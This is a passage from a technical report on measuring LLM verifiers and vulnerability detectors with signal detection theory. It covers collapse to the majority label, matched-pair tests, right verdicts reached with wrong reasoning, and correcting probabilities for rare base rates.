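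Multiplying c by d′ and taking the exponential gives the likelihood ratio at which the judge switches to True. For the second judge it is about 4.1, which by the likelihood-ratio rule would be the ideal threshold for a test set with about 80% False labels. A tester can thus estimate the base rate implied by a judge's behavior. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which measured when language models choose to act, also found that c should be read together with d′. The ratio c/d′ tracked the paper's own estimate of the models' thresholds almost perfectly, while c alone ranked the models less accurately.

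If the model's token probabilities are available, a tester can evaluate the model without a threshold. Each case's score is the log-probability of True minus that of False. Suppose three True cases score −1, −2 and −4, and three False cases score −3, −5 and −6. All the scores are negative, so the model answers False six times and has a balanced accuracy of 50%. But the True case scores higher than the False one in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Moving the threshold to −2.5 would make five of the six answers right.

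*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied this approach to six open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, so its verdicts alone were almost uninformative. The probabilities still ordered the texts, sometimes the wrong way round. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so human texts tended to get higher scores for "AI" than AI texts did. A bias toward one answer can't cause this reversal, because a bias moves every score in the same direction.

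Often only the verdicts are available, and their probabilities may add little anyway, because a model that has written out its reasoning usually gives the matching verdict with near certainty. The two recalls then yield one estimate of d′. One weakness of this estimate is that z is infinite at 0 and 1. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) handles this with the standard log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of True verdicts in each class and 1 to the number of cases in that class. With 500 True and 500 False cases, a model that always answers False then gets a d′ of 0. With 100 True and 900 False cases, the same model gets a d′ of about 0.68 from the correction alone, so a test set for this purpose should have equal numbers of True and False cases.

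The other weakness is the assumption that evidence varies equally within both classes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three models over 168,000 trials. If the assumption held, plotting z(H) against z(F) would give a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes for instruction-tuned models were between 0.52 and 0.63. A model that accepts 84% of True cases and 50% of False ones has a d′ of 1.0. If its slope were 0.6 and it became stricter, accepting only 5% of False cases, its d′ would appear to rise to about 1.7, although only the threshold had moved.

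Repeated sampling helps with both problems. The share of True verdicts among many rollouts on one case can replace the probability score in computing an AUC. A nearly collapsed verifier needs a lot of rollouts. If it answers True 4% of the time on True cases and 1% of the time on False ones, eight rollouts contain no True verdict for 72% of True cases and 92% of False ones.

### Changing the cases and the question

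Besides computing metrics on a fixed test, a tester can change the test and compare the verdicts with what a guesser would give. The table shows results for four models on the earlier balanced set of easy and hard problems, where a problem's difficulty predicts the label 90% of the time. The last column uses matched pairs, each with a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem.

| Model | True verdicts | Balanced accuracy | Both members of a pair right |
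|---|---|---|---|
| Always False | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Random, 10% True | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| Answers from the problem's difficulty | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Right 80% of the time on each label | 50% | 80% | 64% |

The quickest check compares the share of True verdicts with the share of True labels. A large gap reveals a collapse, but a match isn't evidence of judgment. On a test with 90% False labels, the random guesser answers True 10% of the time, exactly matching the labels, while the real judge answers True 26% of the time.

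Changing the label mix of the test separates the real judge, whose accuracy stays at 80%, from the always-False model, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. If the tester only resamples the same cases, the result adds no information, because the tester can already calculate accuracy on any mix from the two recalls. Changing the mix within groups that the model could recognize does add information. For example, the model that answers from difficulty would fail if the tester added many wrong solutions to easy problems.

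Another test is to tell the model the base rate. Laubrock added a sentence stating that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% should move an ideal judge's log-odds by 2.77 on every text. Base models moved by less, while most post-trained models moved by more, which means those post-trained models overweighted the stated base rate.

Matched pairs are the most demanding of these tests, because a model that uses only what the two cases share gets every pair wrong. The vulnerability dataset PrimeVul pairs flawed code with its patched version and sorts a model's two verdicts into four outcomes: both right, both "vulnerable", both "safe", or reversed. Li and colleagues reported the same outcomes for VULPO, counting a flaw as found only if the model identified the right one. In 87.6% of pairs, untrained Qwen3-4B found the target flaw in neither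 version.

The model got both versions right in 7.5% of pairs and both wrong in 3.8%. Random guessing produces both outcomes equally often, so only the difference is evidence that the model can tell flawed code from patched code. In Li and colleagues' attempt to reproduce an earlier method, ReVD, the model got both versions right in 4.6% of pairs and both wrong in 14.8%. That model reported the flaw more often after the patch had removed it, perhaps because the added check drew attention to it.

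Li and colleagues also count pairs that a model gets right at least once in eight attempts. This measure would be nearly worthless for bare verdicts, because the random guesser who answers True 10% of the time would pass 53% of pairs, and a fair coin would pass 90%. Requiring the model to identify the flaw makes passing by luck much less likely.

A tester can reverse the question, asking whether the solution is incorrect instead of whether it is correct. A model that favors the word False will answer False both times. But a verifier that rejects every solution will switch to True every time and look consistent, so the test detects a bias toward one word but not a bias toward rejecting solutions. A milder test swaps the order of the answer options. In Laubrock's tests, this swap alone changed the share of short chat messages that the model OLMo 2 attributed to an AI from 89% to 0%.

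A model may fail the reversed question because it handles negation badly, not because it is guessing. Laubrock also asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A linear probe recovered the right answer from every model's activations almost perfectly, but several base models answered poorly. To avoid the negation, a test can use neutral labels such as A and B and swap their meanings halfway through.

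Finally, the tester can leave the solution blank or replace it with unrelated text to see the model's default verdict. This tests the model, whereas a partial-input audit tests the dataset. A blank input is a poor test if it has a right answer, since a blank solution is indeed incorrect and a blank summary indeed contains no hallucinations. Even a strong default isn't necessarily a problem, because it may disappear when the model has content to judge. It is more useful to compare the model's scores for blank and real inputs. If they hardly differ, the model is making little use of the content.

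### What training curves reveal

Plotting recall for each class during training can reveal guessing from base rates long before a final test. In the collapse that Pan and colleagues recorded, one recall rose as the other fell. Curves that move apart like this indicate that the threshold has shifted, and the average of the two recalls shows whether the classifier also got better at telling true from false.

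Their successful run on Qwen3-1.7B looked quite different. The share of wrong samples that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, and the share of correct samples it discarded stayed around 5%. In terms of signal detection, d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.6. The verifier still accepted half of the wrong samples, but it had learned to distinguish them better. (The paper calls the 5% a false positive rate, although it is the share of correct samples rejected.)

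Very short responses are another warning sign. Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with its extended reasoning turned off. Within 100 steps, the average response shrank from over 500 tokens to little more than a sentence such as "The answer is correct". Verification accuracy stayed well below that of the version that reasoned. But a short response doesn't prove that the model is guessing, since the judge that Xiong and colleagues trained to answer without reasoning still caught 40% of flawed solutions. A long response doesn't rule out guessing either, because a model can guess the verdict and then write a long justification for it.

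### When the verdict is right and the analysis is wrong

Checking a model's analysis requires a reference to compare it with. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled one for known software vulnerabilities from patches, bug reports and developers' discussions. They tested ten models on 114 vulnerable pieces of code and the patched version of each, using two prompts, one of which named the type of flaw to look for. Each model had to give a verdict and state the root cause, and GPT-5 judged whether that cause matched the reference.

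The scoring treats the two labels differently. On vulnerable code, a "vulnerable" verdict that gives the wrong cause counts as a miss. On patched code, a "safe" verdict counts as right without a check of the reasoning. A "vulnerable" verdict on patched code can also count as right if GPT-5 accepts the analysis, for example because the model recognized how the patch works.

Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the faulty line as good practice. Human reviewers disagreed with 9% of GPT-5's "mismatch" labels and 1.5% of its "match" labels. If those error rates also hold among correct verdicts, the corrected share with wrong reasoning is about 29%.

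Many of the right verdicts in this experiment may have been luck. The 2,394 right verdicts came from 4,560 responses, an accuracy of 52.5% on a set where giving the same verdict every time scores 50%. The F1 scores for detection were higher, at about 60% to 65% for Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 67%. Llama-3.1-8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerabilities but identified the right cause for fewer than 10%.

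The true share of unsupported "vulnerable" verdicts is probably higher than 30%, because the 2,394 verdicts also include "safe" ones. Li and colleagues checked only DeepSeek-R1's "vulnerable" verdicts on vulnerable code. Their figures imply that about 66% of its right verdicts had the wrong root cause. Checking whether the model named the right type of flaw, instead of the right root cause, passes almost the same number of verdicts, but partly different ones. About 270 verdicts named the right type but explained the flaw wrongly, and about 270 others explained the flaw correctly but named the wrong type.

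Lu and colleagues also scored matched pairs, and even the best models reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of them. They conclude that a model which identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the 30% is a share of all pairs, including those where the model missed the flaw. A model that identified half of the flaws and got 28% of pairs right would also be right about the patch in 56% of the pairs where it found the flaw.

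In a last test, they rewrote 100 small programs without changing what the programs did, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. F1 for correct reasoning fell by an average of 26.7 points, and by 14.5 points when the prompt named the type of flaw. Without that hint, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69 to 23. Much of the apparently sound reasoning therefore depended on surface features of the code. A rewriting test that scores only verdicts would miss the label-prior shortcut, because a model that always answers "vulnerable" never changes its answer. Such a test needs to be used alongside matched pairs, in which a small change to the code changes the correct verdict.

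## Use in practice: what balanced training costs where one label is rare

A model trained on equal numbers of True and False cases learns a base rate of 50% for each label. In practice, the fault it is meant to detect is often rare, so a model that performed well on a balanced test can raise mostly false alarms.

### A detector that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a detector has 90% recall on both labels, where True means the code is vulnerable. On a balanced test, 90% of the functions it labels True are vulnerable. A company then runs it on 10,000 functions, of which 1% are vulnerable.

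| | Detector answers True | Detector answers False |
|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable functions | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 safe functions | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or 8.3%, are correct. The recalls are the same as before, but there is so much safe code that false alarms outnumber correct ones 11 to 1. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 safe functions, which would require a recall of 99.1% on safe code.

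Training on the natural mix wouldn't strengthen the detector's evidence. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, while the odds against a vulnerability are 99 to 1, so a model that maximized accuracy with this evidence would never raise an alarm.

With 11 false alarms for each real find, checking the alarms is worthwhile if a missed vulnerability does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. A detector trained on balanced labels with equal rewards answers True whenever the evidence favors True, however slightly. At a 1% base rate, that policy is right only if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, so balanced training builds in a ratio that perhaps nobody chose.

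### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

If the detector gives a probability, its user can convert it. The log-odds of True are the log of the likelihood ratio plus the log of the prior odds, and only the prior odds depend on the label mix. Let p be the detector's probability, π the share of True labels in training and π′ the share in use. Subtracting the old prior log-odds and adding the new ones gives the corrected probability p′:

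$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}$$

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) traces such adjustments to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and to a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. After balanced training, the middle term is zero, and for a 1% base rate, the last term is about −4.6.

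| Probability from the balanced model | Probability at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

Skipping the correction does the most harm where people act on the number itself, as they do with a medical risk score. A patient with an ordinary 1% risk would get a score of 50%. The scores still rank patients correctly, so a ranking measure such as the AUC wouldn't reveal the error.

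The correction assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 99% of the cases it scores at 99% are True on the training mix. Small errors near the top of the scale change the corrected figure a lot. If a model gives 99.9% to cases that are True 99% of the time, the corrected figure is 91% instead of 50%.

It also assumes that the mix of cases within each label stays the same when the labels' shares change. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* builds its theory on this assumption, called label shift. The assumption fails for a detector that learned what safe code looks like from patched functions and then judges ordinary ones. It probably also fails for a verifier when the solver it checks improves, because the remaining wrong solutions may be harder to spot.

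Correcting the classifier's probabilities also requires knowing the base rate where it will be used. If the user assumes 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, a corrected probability of 50% should be about 9%.

### Getting a probability out of a written verdict

A model that writes only True or False gives no probability to correct. The probability of the verdict token is a poor substitute, because it is close to 100% after the model has written out its reasoning. Suppose the model gives True a probability of 99.99% in cases where it is right 90% of the time on a balanced set. The correction formula then returns 99% instead of 8.3%.

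One workaround is to sample many verdicts on each case and use the share of True verdicts as a score. *Critique to Verify* (Yang et al.) does this with 16 critiques per solution. To decide whether to answer at all, it averages the scores of all the solutions that reached the chosen answer, so one decision can use up to 256 verdicts.

The same score corresponds to different chances of being correct on different tests. The smaller solver was right in 11.9% of attempts on the 2024 AIME and 75.0% on MATH-500. If the scores were calibrated on balanced data, a score of 0.5 would mean about a 12% chance of being correct on the first test and 75% on the second. A single cutoff for declining to answer is therefore much too lenient on one test or too strict on the other.

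For rare faults, the share of 16 verdicts that report a fault is too coarse to treat as a probability. At a 1% base rate, 15 out of 16 converts to a 13% chance of a fault, and 16 out of 16 converts to certainty. The share also measures how consistent the model is rather than how often it is right. If the detector in the example made the same 990 mistakes in every rollout, all its false alarms would score 16 out of 16, and repeated sampling would leave precision at 8.3%.

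Measuring how often each share occurs on labelled cases is safer. Suppose the detector unanimously flags half of the vulnerable functions and 0.2% of the safe ones. A unanimous alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 250, and at a 1% base rate about 72% of such alarms would be right, though reporting only these alarms would miss half the vulnerabilities. The measurement needs a lot of safe code, because 1,000 safe functions would produce only about two unanimous false alarms.

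For models that answer directly, the verdict token is more useful. In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) multiplied the probability of each label word by a weight. They chose the weights so that the average probabilities over a set of unlabelled texts matched a chosen label mix, in this case an equal one. With FlanT5, a language model from 2022, this raised mean accuracy on the SNLI inference dataset from 45.2% to 78.5% across many prompts and label words. Weights chosen using the labels did only slightly better, at 79.4%.

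A developer could set the target to 1% instead. In the example, the detector would give 10.8% of the functions a near-certain True. Lowering the average probability to 1% would reduce each of those probabilities to about 9%, close to the 8.3% of flagged functions that are actually vulnerable. This works even though the original probabilities were badly calibrated, but it doesn't help pick out the 90 real vulnerabilities from the 1,080 alarms.

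### Training the model to give a rating

Another option is to reward the model for an accurate probability. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B as what they call an Explanatory Verifier. It reads a problem and two solutions, reasons about them and rates each from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely correct). The reward turns a rating v into a probability

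$$\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08\,v$$

and pays log p̂ if the solution is correct and log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong, added up over the two solutions. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected reward is highest when p̂ equals the real chance that the solution is correct. A verifier that is 74% sure should give an 8.

The formula keeps p̂ between 0.1 and 0.9 so that the logarithm can't produce enormous penalties. A score of 10 therefore means only "at least 90%", which converts to "at least 8.3%" at a 1% base rate. This isn't a problem when the verifier is choosing among a competent solver's attempts. But when it is looking for a rare fault, a weak suspicion and a near-certain find would both score 10.

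GRPO can also undo the effect of the scoring rule. Suppose a verifier rates solutions one at a time, 70% of them are correct, and it can't tell which. It splits its ratings of each solution evenly between 5 and 10. The expected reward is −0.69 for a 5 and −0.76 for a 10, so 5 is the better choice. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which gives the rating with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the penalty was. A 10 earns the higher reward on the 70% of solutions that are correct, so training moves the verifier toward 10. Without the division, the large penalties for confident mistakes count in full, and training moves the verifier toward 5.

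Garg and colleagues added the rewards for two solutions, which makes this cancellation incomplete. The cancellation may still explain why squared error often pushed their ratings to the extremes, which led them to avoid it as a reward. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, so it shouldn't do this by itself.

Before training, the model gave high ratings to nearly everything. Training improved its judgments on every kind of pair, including those with two wrong solutions. In a later stage, the ratings bunched around 5, which Garg and colleagues took as a sign that the problems were too hard for the allowed response length. They doubled the length limit, added a small reward for varied outputs and dropped the hardest problems. If correct and wrong solutions are equally common, 5 is the best rating for a verifier with no evidence, so a verifier can still use the label-prior shortcut on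 a rating scale. The shortcut is easier to detect there, though, because guesses appear as ratings near 5.

The paper's evidence of calibration is a wider gap between the ratings of correct and wrong solutions, and less variation in the ratings. These are signs of better discrimination, but they don't show that solutions rated 8 are correct 74% of the time.

### Detectors tested on rarer faults

Research on vulnerability detection encountered both sides of this problem before language models became the main tool for the task. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) found datasets in which only 6% of the examples were vulnerable. It attributed the poor results of ready-made detectors partly to the difference between the mix of labels in their training data and the mix in the test data. Retraining them on the unbalanced data made them favor the majority class and miss many vulnerabilities.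 In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024), four detectors trained on a mix like that of the test still produced many false alarms.

*R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested newer detectors on a range of label mixes. A large model wrote one sound and one flawed analysis of each function, with the flawed one arguing for the wrong label. A 1.5B model then learned through ORPO to prefer the sound analysis. ORPO learns from fixed pairs of responses, so the results may not carry over to GRPO. For comparison, the team fine-tuned one copy of the 1.5B model on the sound analyses alone and another as a classifier that gives no reasoning. All three models were trained on balanced data.

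The test sets for C# and Java ranged from one to ten safe functions per vulnerable one. R2Vul had the highest F1 at every ratio in both languages, but all three detectors did far worse when vulnerabilities were rare. The false alarm rates and predicted F1 in the Java table are calculated from the published scores, assuming that every test used the same 153 vulnerable functions.

| Detector | F1 at 1:1 | F1 at 1:10 | F1 predicted at 1:10 | False alarm rate at 1:1 | False alarm rate at 1:10 |
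|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Vul | 85.5 | 39.2 | 43 | 23% | 28% |
| Fine-tuned on sound analyses | 79.2 | 35.4 | 33 | 34% | 31% |
| Plain classifier | 79.0 | 33.2 | 40 | 22% | 30% |

The prediction keeps each detector's recalls fixed and changes only the label mix. It accounts for most of the fall, so the detectors hardly got worse at classifying code. R2Vul's precision dropped from 80% to about 25% mainly because there was more safe code to flag by mistake.

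The plain classifier fell about 7 points further than predicted because it flagged the added safe functions more often than the original ones. This violates the label-shift assumption, so a correction based only on the new base rate would not have accounted for the extra drop. R2Vul's smaller rise in false alarms could be due to chance, since the balanced test had only about 154 safe functions. In an August 2025 revision, Weyssow and colleagues added a light calibration step that lowers the false alarm rate on unbalanced mixes.

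Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a supervised classifier to predict where an agent trained in a simulator would make serious errors in the real world. These blind spots were rare, so the team repeated examples of them until the classes were balanced. They then used 30% of the data, with the original class proportions, to reset the threshold so that the classifier flagged blind spots as often as they occurred in the training data.

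The method only needs cases ranked from least to most suspicious, so the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. When the number of alarms equals the number of real faults, precision and recall are equal, because both are the number of correct alarms divided by the same total. Matching the two numbers is a reasonable default, but it ignores the consequences of errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the threshold should be lower when errors are worse than asking for help.

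In one version of their FlappyBird game, an agent that asked for help at the predicted blind spots scored −125 on average while asking 14% of the time, compared with −316 for an agent that never asked. With less informative training feedback, the agent asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. That feedback had labelled dangerous states as safe, an error that changing the threshold can't correct. All the methods in the comparison used the same balancing and resetting, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the reset contributed.

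### Whether to balance at all

If the probabilities need correcting anyway, a developer could train on the natural mix of examples and account for how serious each kind of error is afterwards. The best evidence for this approach comes from Autor and colleagues, who trained networks to recognize diseases in chest X-rays. In one version, they weighted one disease 99 times as heavily as any other class during training. In the other, they trained without weights and applied the 99-to-1 weighting to the finished probabilities. They scored both versions by the weighted loss, which the weighted training was minimizing.

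For pneumonia, which made up 0.3% of the training data, the loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with later adjustment. The worst of five adjusted runs did better than the best of five weighted runs. When the weights made every class count equally, which is the closest analogue of balancing, the losses were 0.723 and 0.696 respectively. The effect on decisions was smaller. A measure of their value rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for two of the other three diseases.

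Autor and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a loss function determines both which output is best given the model's current information and how much the model gains by learning more. With a weight of 99, the best output is already 92% for a case with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a case with a 50% chance, so the model gains little by learning to tell these cases apart.

This explanation best fits the paper's image-recognition tests, where the classes were equally common to begin with and adjusting afterwards cut the weighted loss by 15% and 27%. For a disease as rare as pneumonia, most cases start far below a 10% chance, where the weighted output still changes steeply with the evidence. The noise from giving a few examples very large weights may matter more here. According to the paper, earlier work on two-class classifiers, like the ones in this report, found much less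 difference between the two approaches.

*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* instead recommends rebalancing for developers who want good performance on both labels. The alternative it considers is to train on the natural mix and then convert the model's probabilities to those for a balanced mix. This conversion magnifies errors in the original probabilities by a factor of up to about 7 when 10% of cases are positive and 70 when 1% are. For simple models, the paper's bounds imply that when 1% of cases are positive, conversion could need 100 times as many rare examples as rebalancing to reach the same accuracy.

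These are upper bounds, so the real gap may be much smaller. In the X-ray experiment with equal class weights, conversion did better. The paper also measures success on a balanced mix, but a developer who cares about accuracy on the natural mix needs no conversion after training on it and so avoids the magnified error.

Neither paper tests reinforcement learning, where the outcome depends on the reward. With a 0/1 reward, a model trained on the natural mix may collapse into always giving the common label, which leaves nothing for a threshold to adjust. It is safer to balance the labels during training and set the threshold afterwards. Unequal rewards for the two labels can have the same effect as balancing, provided that GRPO's normalization doesn't cancel them.

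With a scoring rule as the reward, the natural mix is much less risky, because using even weak evidence raises the expected reward. Suppose the earlier judge, which is right 80% of the time, is trained on a set with 90% False labels. Under the 0/1 reward, its best policy is to ignore its evidence. Under an unrestricted logarithmic reward, using the evidence raises the average from −0.33 to −0.25. The natural mix also keeps more of the cases that cause false alarms. If 1% of safe functions closely resemble vulnerable ones, the company's 9,900 safe functions include 99 such look-alikes, while a balanced set with 100 safe functions has about one. A detector trained on that one example is unlikely to learn the difference, and no later correction can fix this. If a developer has to balance the labels, reweighting or repeating the examples with the rare label keeps these look-alikes in the training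 set.

The choice matters less for a verifier that only ranks solutions to the same problem, because the base-rate correction doesn't change their order. The correction does matter when the system must decide whether the best solution is good enough to return.
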